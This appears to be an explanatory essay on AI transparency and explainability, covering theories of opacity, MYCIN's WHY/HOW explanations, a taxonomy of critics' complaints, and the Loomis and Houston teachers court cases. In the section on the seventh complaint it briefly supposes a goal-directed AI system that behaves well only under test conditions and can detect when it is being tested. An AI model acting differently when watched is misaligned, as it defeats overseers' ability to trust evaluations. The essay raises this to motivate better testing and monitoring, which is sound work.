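# Transparency and Explainability of Intelligent Systems: What Critics Ask For and Which Explanations Answer Them

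## What does it mean to call a machine opaque?

A machine is opaque to a person when that person cannot learn, or cannot understand, what they need to know about how it reaches its outputs. People have made this complaint about computers for half a century. It has more force now that software trained on data, rather than written line by line, helps make important decisions. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, mentions decisions about who gets a loan, a job or parole, and who goes to prison. Critics usually ask for *transparency*, meaning that information about a system, its makers or its use is available to someone who needs it. A research field called explainable AI tries to supply part of that information.

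Requests for transparency are often vague. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission named transparency as one of seven requirements for AI, and Andrada and colleagues complain that the group never defined the word. The group asked for four different things under that heading: traceable data, decisions explained in a way that suits the person concerned, notice to people that they are dealing with a machine, and a statement of the system's capabilities and limitations. A hospital could state its system's capabilities and limitations without doing any of the other three.

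### Written programs and learned ones

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. (The system and all figures given for it below are invented.) A digital X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a grid of a million brightness values. The software has to turn those values into a single score for pneumonia between 0 and 1.

One way to build a program that detects pneumonia is to write the rules by hand. A programmer learns from a radiologist that pneumonia tends to show as a whitish patch where the lung should be dark with air. The programmer then writes instructions to find the outline of the lungs, measure the brightness of the lower third on each side, and raise the score by 0.3 if one side is much brighter than the other. The program may be poor, but the programmer had a reason for every line.

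The other way starts from data. The developers collect 200,000 old films that radiologists have already labelled as pneumonia (1) or no pneumonia (0). They choose an architecture, which here means the layout of a *neural network*: layers of small arithmetical units called neurons, each feeding the next layer. A neuron multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

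$$\text{output} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The network's weights and constants are its *parameters*. Suppose it has 25 million. They start out as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. Training runs a film through the network and uses a loss function to measure how far the score is from the label. If the loss is the squared difference, a film with label 1 and score 0.30 has a loss of $(1-0.30)^2 = 0.49$. The learning algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts all 25 million accordingly. Next time the same film might score 0.31, for a loss of about 0.476. The algorithm repeats this over all the films, many times. The developers then test the network on films they kept out of training. They accept it if it does well. If it doesn't, they adjust the settings and train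 again, a routine that *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes.

Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they typically do not choose the parameter values. To that extent, Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not decide how the system solves the problem. OpenAI describes its own work similarly in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), saying that it designs "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

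Developers can inspect every part of the finished network, since all 25 million numbers sit in a file on their disk. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, finds "black box" an odd name for something so open to inspection, and thinks it more accurate to say that people don't understand it. The numbers are hard to interpret partly because their effects depend on one another. A single weight of 0.0137 scales the output of one neuron on its way into another, but how much that matters for a given film depends on how thousands of other neurons respond to the same film. Zednik makes this point too, and adds that what a network has learned about the world often does not map neatly onto individual parameters, so knowing their values may be the wrong sort of knowledge anyway. Whole neurons can also be hard to interpret. In the language models that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable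 circuits* (2025) takes as its starting point, neurons become active in patterns that match no human concept.

The difficulty is older than neural networks. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a "mountain of computer tape" in which you would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature.

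Stein and Raidl point out that even designers with full access to the training process fail to understand how it shapes a network, a problem they call *learning opacity*. They attribute it to the dynamics of training, in which a slightly different random start can lead to a very different network, updates affect later updates, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Since learning depends on these properties, they conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. That may be right, but their argument is mainly about how the parameters came to have their values, and a finished network might be understandable even if nobody can reconstruct how training produced it.

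### Opaque to whom?

The definition philosophers cite most often comes from Humphreys, who had computer simulations in mind. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque to all humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

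The X in that definition can be a different person each time, so Zednik concludes that no system is opaque in itself. The hand-written X-ray program is clear to the programmer and opaque to the patient. The contrast is less sharp with the trained network, since its developer is ignorant of a good deal too. Still, the developer knows which hospitals the films came from, how the network did on the test films and which kinds of film it handles badly. The patient knows none of this, and may not know that any software was involved.

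The developer does not always know the most, either. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it may decide to move any film scoring above 0.6 to the front of the radiologist's queue, a rule the developer might never hear about. The patient is an *affected person*, someone subject to a decision based partly on the output, who usually neither chose the system nor operates it. Zednik describes similar roles for software that assesses loans. A bank teller has to know what kind of entry the income field takes, while an engineer has to know what happens between the inputs and the risk score, which the teller would have no use for knowing.

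Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is too unclear for Humphreys to rely on. If we divide a simulation into a few big steps, a scientist can know something about each of them, so the simulation isn't opaque. Nobody can know all the steps if each is a single addition, but then it is doubtful that every step is relevant. Beisbart argues that the agent's interests can't determine what counts as relevant either, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about it. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

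That is an improvement, particularly because it makes opacity a matter of degree and brings in understanding. But it refers to humans in general, so it loses the difference between the developer and the patient. We can keep that difference and still meet the objection by asking what a person needs to know in their role, rather than what they happen to be curious about. A patient deciding whether to start treatment needs to know how often the score is wrong, even if she has never thought to ask.

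The 2009 definition is also limited by its focus on steps. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents, which discussions of AI tend to confuse. An engineer could follow every multiplication a network performs on one chest X-ray and still not know whether it was responding to fluid in the lung or to the make of the X-ray machine. Humphreys himself later described deep networks as suffering from "representational opacity", according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026).

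### Three kinds of explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of the X-ray system could be asking for any of three documents.

| Kind of explanation | What it states | What it might look like for the X-ray system (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of competence | What the system does well, where it fails, how often, and how sure it is in a given case | On 5,000 films from hospitals that supplied no training data, the system flagged 91% of the pneumonias and 7% of the healthy lungs. On films from portable bedside machines it flagged only 72% of the pneumonias. This film scored 0.83, and about 83 in 100 patients with scores like that had pneumonia. |
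| Explanation of mechanism | The internal parts and steps that produce the outputs | Early layers respond to edges and textures. A later group of neurons combines these into a response to whitish patches low in the lung, and the final layer raises the score when that response is much stronger on one side. |
| Explanation of a decision | Why one particular output came out as it did | This film scored 0.83 chiefly because of the patch at the base of the right lung. Without the patch it would have scored 0.15. |

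We can measure how well a network detects pneumonia by counting its errors on labelled films, without looking inside it. A description of the network's internal mechanism could be correct in every detail even if the network misses half of all pneumonias. A radiologist who had only an explanation of a single decision could check it against the film in front of her, but she would not know how well the system performs on bedside films.

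Each kind can also go wrong in a different way. The last sentence of the competence entry is a claim of *calibration*, which means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 50 in 100 patients with scores around 0.83 turned out to have pneumonia, the score would mislead anyone who read it as a probability. Such figures are meant to support *appropriate reliance*, in which the radiologist follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

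The usual problem with explanations of decisions is their *faithfulness*, or how closely they match what produced the output. An explanation of a network that is not itself readable is generally *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces it after the output. Suppose that radiographers at one hospital clip a small metal letter to the films of very sick patients, and the network has come to rely on that letter. Removing the patch in the right lung would then leave the score at 0.83. The explanation in the table would be false, but the radiologist would probably find it convincing because she would have pointed to the patch herself.

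### A program that could recite its rules

People were already demanding explanations in the 1970s, when Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of rules acquired from experts. Rule 009, for example, identifies an organism as *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8, if it is gram-negative (a result of a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) and round.

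*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, whose group at M.I.T. had written a program that made good decisions about kidney failure, argued that good decisions were not enough, because experts also needed to see the steps and facts in a deduction so that they could correct them. Over the next two years the Stanford team made explanation a major part of the project, and Randall Davis turned Shortliffe's command into two, WHY and HOW.

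In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a session that shows how the WHY and HOW commands worked. The program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, the program printed a translation of Rule 037. The organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY gave the reason for trying to identify the family. When asked HOW it had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, the program cited Rule 027. When asked how it had established that the organism was gram-negative, it printed "You said so" with the number of the question the physician had answered. The program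 kept a tree-shaped record of every goal and every rule tried, and it moved up the tree to answer WHY and down to answer HOW.

In MYCIN, explaining a decision meant displaying the part of the mechanism that had produced it. The printed text was a translation of the rule the program had run, so the explanation was almost automatically faithful. The 0.8 in a rule expressed how strongly an expert believed the conclusion given the premises, and was not calculated by counting patients. A physician could type WHY to see MYCIN's reasoning, but not to learn how often it was wrong.

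For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians, who rated fifteen statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first at 1.42, ahead of portability at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45.

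The figures don't show that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. The low-scoring statement demanded perfection, and a physician can reject that demand while caring a great deal about error rates. None of the fifteen statements proposed that a system should report its error rate, so we don't know how physicians would have ranked an explanation of competence. The sample was also sympathetic to computing. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were those who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, but a page later they say there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently. The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted, so it doesn't show whether explanations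 would have improved their decisions.

Even in MYCIN, reciting rules was a limited form of explanation because the rules lacked what *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls support knowledge, the reasons why a conclusion follows from its premises. A reminder of the rules was enough for a specialist who already knew most of them, but not for students, as the team saw when it examined how MYCIN's explanations would work for teaching.

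The method fails with a learned model. MYCIN's printouts were readable because each rule meant something by itself, in words physicians already used, and because a short chain of rules was enough to account for a conclusion. The nearest thing to a rule in the X-ray network is a weighted sum. One could translate it into English as an instruction to multiply the brightness of the first dot by 0.0137, subtract 0.0021 times the brightness of the second, and so on through 25 million parameters. The printout would be faithful, but no radiologist could use it. Any account short enough to read has to leave out nearly all of it, and someone then has to show that the part left in is what produced the score.

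## What do critics of opaque machines want?

Critics of opaque systems all ask for "transparency", but they want different things, so we need to work out what each of them is missing. Some want to know whether a machine was involved, or whom to call when it goes wrong, and a company can tell them this without understanding how the network works. Others can't get what they want until someone understands the network, though few of them want an explanation of every parameter.

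### A spam filter that is opaque in three ways

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), and several later writers start from her distinction. The first is that companies and governments keep some systems secret. The second is that most people lack the training to read code. The third is that machine learning optimises over very many dimensions at once, which doesn't match the scale at which humans reason or the way they interpret things.

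One of her examples is a spam filter, simplified here with invented numbers. The filter has a list of 10,000 words, and training has given each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of spam. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and sends the email to the spam folder if the total is above 1. Someone writes that she is a minister's widow who needs help to transfer 20 million dollars. "Million" contributes 0.8, "transfer" 0.6, "dear" 0.3, "widow" 0.1 and "help" −0.2. If the other words contribute nothing, the total is 1.6, and the email goes to spam.

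The mail provider probably keeps the weights secret. It has a decent reason, since a spammer who knew them would write "seven figures" instead of "million". But a user whose genuine email about a house purchase has vanished can't find out why. The provider could solve that by disclosing the weights to her, or to an auditor if it is worried about spammers.

If it publishes everything, the user has a file of program text and another of 10,000 numbers. She can't read either without some training or help from someone who has it.

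A programmer could follow the sum above in ten seconds, but it is an odd sort of reason. A human reader recognises an old swindle, in which a stranger promises a fortune to anyone who first helps with a small payment. Nothing in the filter represents that story. It would compute 1.6 whatever order the words came in, and it gives little weight to "widow", on which the appeal to sympathy depends. The weights can also mislead. If "million" and "transfer" nearly always appear in the same emails, training could have given 1.4 to one and nothing to the other, and the filter would have worked about as well. So we can't read 0.6 as a measure of how suspicious the word "transfer" is. Publishing the filter or teaching people to program would not help with these problems.

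### Rules that people can follow but not defend

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) adapt Burrell's scheme for lawyers. They argue that secrecy and the need for expertise have little to do with machine learning in particular. A bank can also hide a paper rulebook, or write one that only specialists can follow. In their view, two other properties set learned models apart, and critics keep confusing one with the other.

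A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot make sense of them by inspection. Selbst and Barocas list four mathematical properties that affect how easy a model is to understand. Suppose a lending model's score depends partly on income. If the model is linear, each extra $1,000 of income changes the score by the same amount. If it is monotonic, extra income always moves the score in the same direction. If it is continuous, a small pay rise never makes the score jump. The fourth property, dimensionality, is the number of variables, and nobody can picture more than three at once. The spam filter's sum is linear, so it is hard to grasp mainly because it has 10,000 dimensions. Selbst and Barocas's minimum test of understanding, borrowed from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person could run the model in their head and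 predict the output for a given input.

A model can pass that test and still be *nonintuitive*. In an invented example, a bank refuses anyone whose phone battery is below 15% when they apply, because 9% of such people default on their loans, compared with 4% of other people. Anyone can apply this rule in their head. A refused applicant who is told the rule has a complete and faithful explanation, but she will still want to know why her battery level is related to whether she would repay a loan. Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" to mean that people have no intuition to consult. They avoid "counterintuitive" because it suggests that the result is the opposite of what people expect.

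The two properties need different remedies. An inscrutable model needs a description of its rules that people can understand. The battery applicant already has a description of the rule and wants a justification for it. People usually don't notice this difference because they supply the justification by intuition. If a bank says it refused someone because of a large unpaid debt, the explanation also sounds like a justification. For rules that intuition can't justify, Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. This record would help a regulator. It would less clearly help the applicant, since it might show that the bank took care in deciding to look at batteries without showing that the rule is justified.

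Critics often say that the main problem with such rules is that they rest on correlation, and that models should use causes instead. Selbst and Barocas reply that the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange, which seems right. They also say that a causal model's only advantage would be more reliable predictions, because it would be deterministic. That goes too far. A causal model need not be deterministic, since smoking causes lung cancer but not in every smoker. It also lets people work out what would happen if they changed something. An applicant who charges her phone gets past the battery rule but is no more likely to repay. If low batteries are correlated with irregular shift work, and the irregular pay causes missed payments, it would be much more useful for her to know about the pay than about the battery.

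### What is hidden, and who could find it out?

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people, not opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. A skilled person might not know which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, or what happened on one particular run, including the hardware and the data. Creel calls the corresponding forms of transparency functional, structural and run transparency, and argues that we can have any of them without the others.

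The examples are mostly from science. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but when they compared the results of two standard software packages, in work published in 2017, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, corrupting the data even when the algorithm and the code are both fine. Someone who has a neural network's weights and the image it is classifying has the code and the run but lacks the algorithm. Creel notes that "the algorithm" is ambiguous here, since it could mean the procedure by which the network learned or the one it ended up with. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* similarly distinguishes opacity of training from opacity of inference, meaning the use of the trained network.

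Creel discusses a harder case, the risk scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the score counts earlier arrests, and the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the score will be skewed even if the algorithm and the code have no errors. Creel treats this as a matter of run transparency because the problem lies in the data, but nobody could discover it by studying the run without also knowing something about how the police make arrests.

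Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, separates *outward* transparency, which concerns a system's relations with developers, users and the public, from *functional* transparency, which concerns its inner workings. (Creel uses "functional" more narrowly.) Walmsley describes three forms of outward transparency. Developers can be open about their motives and values, portray honestly what the system can and can't do, and make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. When he wrote, the airline Aer Lingus had a chatbot that took customers' first messages on Twitter and disclosed that it was a bot only if someone asked.

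Walmsley thinks that developers and companies can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest. Honesty is enough in the case of the chatbot, but someone has to measure a system's capabilities before anyone can disclose them. If a hospital has never tested its X-ray software on films from bedside machines, it can honestly tell the radiologist only that it doesn't know how well the software works on them.

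He then divides functional transparency into two kinds, using the example of COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from a 137-item questionnaire. A prisoner with a risk score of 80% might ask how the program arrived at that score, and an answer would give her *token* transparency. She might also ask how it weighs answers about housing against answers about education, which is a question of *type* transparency. With all the weights and her own answers, she could work out her score. But if she learns only that four of her answers raised it, she knows little about how the program treats anyone else.

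In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Müller (2025) distinguishes kinds of opacity by who could discover the reason for a decision. Opacity is *shallow* if the affected person doesn't know why a bank's system refused her but the bank could find out if it wanted to. The problem is then the bank's power over her, which a better algorithm wouldn't change. Opacity is *standard* if the experts don't know the reason either. Müller doesn't make it entirely clear whether they could overcome standard opacity through research, an unfortunate gap because a good deal of money now funds such attempts.

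His third kind, *deep* opacity, is one that no expert could remove. In the abstract he describes it as being unable to know what a system might do, which sounds alarming, but his argument is about data. Nobody who holds a dataset can know what future methods might extract from it, or what it would reveal in combination with another dataset. They therefore can't promise anonymity, and the people in the dataset can't give informed consent. The remedy is to avoid having the revealing data in the first place. For example, a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have taken an illegal drug, and each tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. If $p$ is the true proportion of drug takers, the expected proportion of yes answers is

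$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If 400 people say yes, then $p$ is about $2 \times (0.40 - 0.25) = 0.30$. The researcher gets her estimate without ever holding a list of drug takers, because any yes may be due to the coin. This complaint about privacy is serious, but it concerns what people could learn from stored data and has little to do with how a machine reaches its outputs.

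### Seven complaints

These distinctions describe knowledge that somebody lacks. This lack becomes a complaint when a particular person needs the knowledge to do something. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* mentions people who need to know how a system reached a decision about them so that they can challenge or appeal it. It adds that most research on explainable AI aims to help interested parties assess whether a decision is justified. The list below comes from asking, for each distinction, who would complain and what they would do next.

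| Complaint | Who might make it | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information is withheld | A patient who never learned that software had scored her X-ray; a journalist whose questions a company refuses to answer | Disclosure that the system exists and how people use it, or access for an independent auditor where there is a good reason for secrecy |
| 2. The information is available but they can't understand it | A customer with a file of source code; an engineer with a file of parameters | An account in terms they already use, or an expert who can read the original for them; if experts can't read it either, a simpler model or better methods of analysis |
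| 3. Users can't tell when to rely on the system | A radiologist deciding whether to overrule a score of 0.83 | Error rates for cases like this one, known weaknesses, and calibrated confidence |
| 4. The system may be right for bad or unlawful reasons | A bank regulator; a lawyer who suspects discrimination | Evidence of which factors drive the outputs, and a justification for using them |
| 5. Affected people can't contest or change the outcome | A refused loan applicant; a prisoner denied parole | The grounds in their own case, someone with the power to reverse the decision, and advice on what they could change |
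| 6. Nobody answers for it | A patient whose pneumonia the system missed | A named person or organisation with a duty to explain, correct and compensate, and records of what happened |
| 7. The system may pursue something other than what its tests show | A safety researcher; a deployer about to let a system act with less supervision | Evidence that holds outside the test conditions, from varied tests, monitoring in use or inspection of the mechanism |

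The last complaint is the least familiar. Creel has a mild example. In 2015 Google researchers took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and worked backwards, generating images of whatever it responded to most strongly. Its dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suspected that it had never seen a dumbbell without someone lifting it. It had been identifying dumbbells successfully, so they would have been unlikely to notice from its successes alone. (Researchers have since found more precise ways to look inside networks, such as tracing small circuits of connected neurons.)

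An image classifier that has learned the wrong concept of a dumbbell is fairly harmless. The complaint matters more for a system that takes many steps towards a goal. Training and testing reward behaviour that scores well under test conditions, but that behaviour might not be what the developers wanted, and the difference could go unnoticed until conditions change. If the system can also detect when it is being tested, good test results are even weaker evidence that it does what the developers wanted.

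### Where the complaints merge and where they come apart

The first two complaints are worth keeping apart because once a file is public, somebody else can analyse it for a patient. On her own, she can learn no more from a published file of 25 million numbers than from a secret one, so for her the two complaints amount to the same thing. A company could even publish the file just to silence the complaint about secrecy.

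The complaint about bad reasons can also overlap with the one about tests. The X-ray network described earlier had learned to look for the metal letter that radiographers clip to the films of very sick patients. The letter is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, and if the test films come from the same hospital, the network will score well on them and then fail elsewhere. Discovering that it relies on the letter would therefore support both complaints. A lending model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity raises only the first, because it does this both in tests and in use, so its behaviour after launch will not surprise anyone who tested it. Its scores could also be accurate and well calibrated, which would satisfy a loan officer who wanted to know when to rely on them but would not address the lawyer's complaint.

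The person who uses a system and the person it affects can also need different information. Suppose a bank finds that 5 in every 100 scores rest on an error in the applicant's records, such as a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name. The loan officer now knows to check the records, but the figure doesn't help an applicant whose record is wrong unless someone with the power to correct it lets her see it. In that case, she may not need an explanation of the model. Her case supports Walmsley's argument that people can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. An applicant whose records are correct, but who thinks the model gives too much weight to one of them, would find it harder to challenge the decision without knowing the weights.

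A manufacturer that pays compensation for every pneumonia its software misses is answering for the software, even if nobody understands the network. Volunteers might publish a model with all its code and training data and then disband, leaving nobody to answer for it. Müller holds that people can't be responsible for what they cannot know, which is plausible for blame, but the law can make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen.

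Critics can pursue some of their other complaints even when a system's workings are secret, as the case of COMPAS shows. Its makers treat the calculation as a trade secret, and some American defendants have not been able to cross-examine it as they would a human witness. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what people had gone on to do. As Walmsley reports, African Americans were almost twice as likely as Caucasians to have had a higher-risk label and then not reoffended. Two years later Dressel and Farid found that its predictions were not significantly better than those of untrained people. Neither study needed access to the calculation. The first result bears on the complaint about bad reasons, and the second on whether a judge should rely on the score.

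Studying the outputs has limits, however. If two groups reoffend at different rates, the program's error rates can differ between them even though it treats everyone's answers identically, so ProPublica's comparison does not show what caused the disparity. Walmsley also points out that discrimination is easier to detect across a group than in one person's case, because someone can usually find a plausible defence of any single decision. A prisoner who suspects her score is unfair therefore can't settle the matter with statistics.

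### What the builders of multi-agent systems said

All of these distinctions come from scholars reasoning about what people need. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents based on language models pass messages and tasks to one another. Eight had technical jobs and five worked in roles such as design or product management. All had built a tool that people used in daily work, and all used such systems themselves.

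The interviewees disagreed about what transparency meant. For some, it meant that users should know a system's limits. One remarked that companies launching a product list what it can do but very rarely what it can't. Another thought it was too early to offer users much transparency, and wanted developers to see the inner workings so that they could find faults. A third wanted to know, at every moment, what information an agent had when it made a decision, because that was where corruption could enter. Others wanted a log of which agent had fetched what and why it had picked a particular tool, published code that outsiders could use to reproduce the results, or documents for auditors describing the training data.

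Naik and colleagues sort these wishes by whether they serve developers, users or governance, and note that they can conflict. A full record of messages between agents may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs to check. Most of the wishes fit easily into the seven complaints. Debugging fits less well, because developers already have every message. Their problem is most like that of the engineer with a file of parameters, who has all the information but can't find the part that matters.

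One interviewee's team had tried prompting the models to estimate their confidence in each reply, and thought this gave users some idea of whether to trust it. That might help with reliance, but only if the estimates are calibrated, and the published account reports no check of this. None of the themes covers contesting a decision, perhaps because the interviewees had mostly built tools for work such as automation and creative exploration, where no one is awaiting a decision such as a loan approval. The views of thirteen volunteers from one company don't show how common such views are among builders generally, let alone what patients or borrowers think.

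The "catch-22" in the title comes from an interviewee who thought transparency essential for businesses to trust these systems in the long run, but said that new customers don't ask for it at first and instead want to be convinced that the system works. The interviewee imagined them saying "prove it". That makes the catch-22 look less severe, because a customer who says "prove it" is asking how well the system performs and where it fails, which is a request for an explanation of competence. Some of the other interviewees counted a statement of what a system can and can't do as transparency.

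## When is the complaint about the people who run the machine?

Two of the seven complaints are mostly about organisations. One is that someone is withholding information, and the other is that nobody answers for what a system does. Both can result from choices, such as a company keeping its method secret or a public body buying a system without checking it. People have challenged such choices in court with mixed results. In two American cases involving trade secrets, a defendant in Wisconsin lost in 2016, and a group of teachers in Texas got much of what they wanted in 2017.

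### Eric Loomis's risk score

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, concerned COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. All three were high. In the same report, Wisconsin's corrections department warned that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway, and the judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation. He imposed consecutive sentences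 of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, does not disclose how it weighs the answers. Loomis argued that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, gave him the right to verify that the information behind his sentence was accurate, and that he couldn't do so without knowing the weights. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared men with other men.

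The court ruled against Loomis, and no justice dissented. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests, so he could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. The court ruled that in future judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required every such report to include a written warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority offenders, that nobody has validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

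Seeing the 21 answers would have let Loomis spot an arrest that belonged to another man, but not a programming error or an arrest that counted for twice as much as it should. The warning has a similar weakness, because a judge who reads it learns to be wary of the score but not how much to discount it.

Some of the ignorance in the case had little to do with the trade secret. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, and the court had refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The state could also have measured how well COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin by checking which of the people it had scored reoffended. New York had done such a study and found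 the accuracy satisfactory. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections officers statewide in 2012 and still hadn't completed a study four years later.

### The Houston teachers' scores

The Texas case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), was about a statistical method for judging teachers. From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved, and for some years this made up half of a teacher's overall rating. The software company SAS calculated the scores. Roughly, it compared the average improvement of a teacher's students with the average across the state, and then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance:

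$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{teacher's score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a teacher's students improved by 2.98 points less than expected and the standard error was 1.5. Her index would be about −1.99, which the district called "below". With a shortfall of 3.02 points, it would be about −2.01, or "well below". An expert for the teachers testified that there is no meaningful difference between those two index values. But the district's policy was to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined "ineffective" by these scores. In 2012 it had also made low scores grounds for not renewing a contract.

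SAS refused to reveal its algorithms to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to. It conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score, and the teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. The district also told teachers that it couldn't recalculate just one score. It would have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge, Stephen Smith, wrote of "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher would have needed the data behind everyone else's scores to be sure that her own was right.

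Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory samples were destroyed. The appeal court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, and in May 2017 he refused to throw out their claim that the district's procedure was unfair. The ruling came before trial and decided only that the claim could go ahead. The two sides settled in October. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher while she has no independent way to test or challenge them. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The district had stopped using the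 SAS scores before the settlement.

The teachers' victory was narrow. Of the seven complaints, they won on withheld information but lost on bad reasons. Smith counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, by its own method, from the right data. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. Smith wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that there was pretty good evidence that the scores were correlated with effectiveness. If SAS had published everything and its calculations had been correct, the district could probably have kept dismissing teachers by a method they thought absurd.

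### Why the teachers did better than Loomis

Loomis's judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said they were enough. In Houston, low scores were an official reason for ending a contract, and the district had told some teachers so by letter. Loomis could read and check the answers about his own record, but a teacher's score depended on the results of students she had never met.

Neither court made a company reveal anything. Smith wrote that when a public agency bases such decisions on a secret algorithm and can't provide minimum due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. That seems better than Wisconsin's warnings, because it gives the next school district a reason to insist on a product its teachers can check. It is less clear that this remedy would have been right for Loomis, because the Wisconsin justices worried that judges without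 such tools would fall back on intuition, which is also hard to check.

The teachers got this far without learning how SAS calculated the scores. The evidence that helped them was mostly about the district: its target for removing teachers, its policy on contracts, and its admission that it had never audited a score. (Loomis had less of this kind to work with, since the corrections department had warned against the very use he objected to.)

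### Is "inscrutable" a category error?

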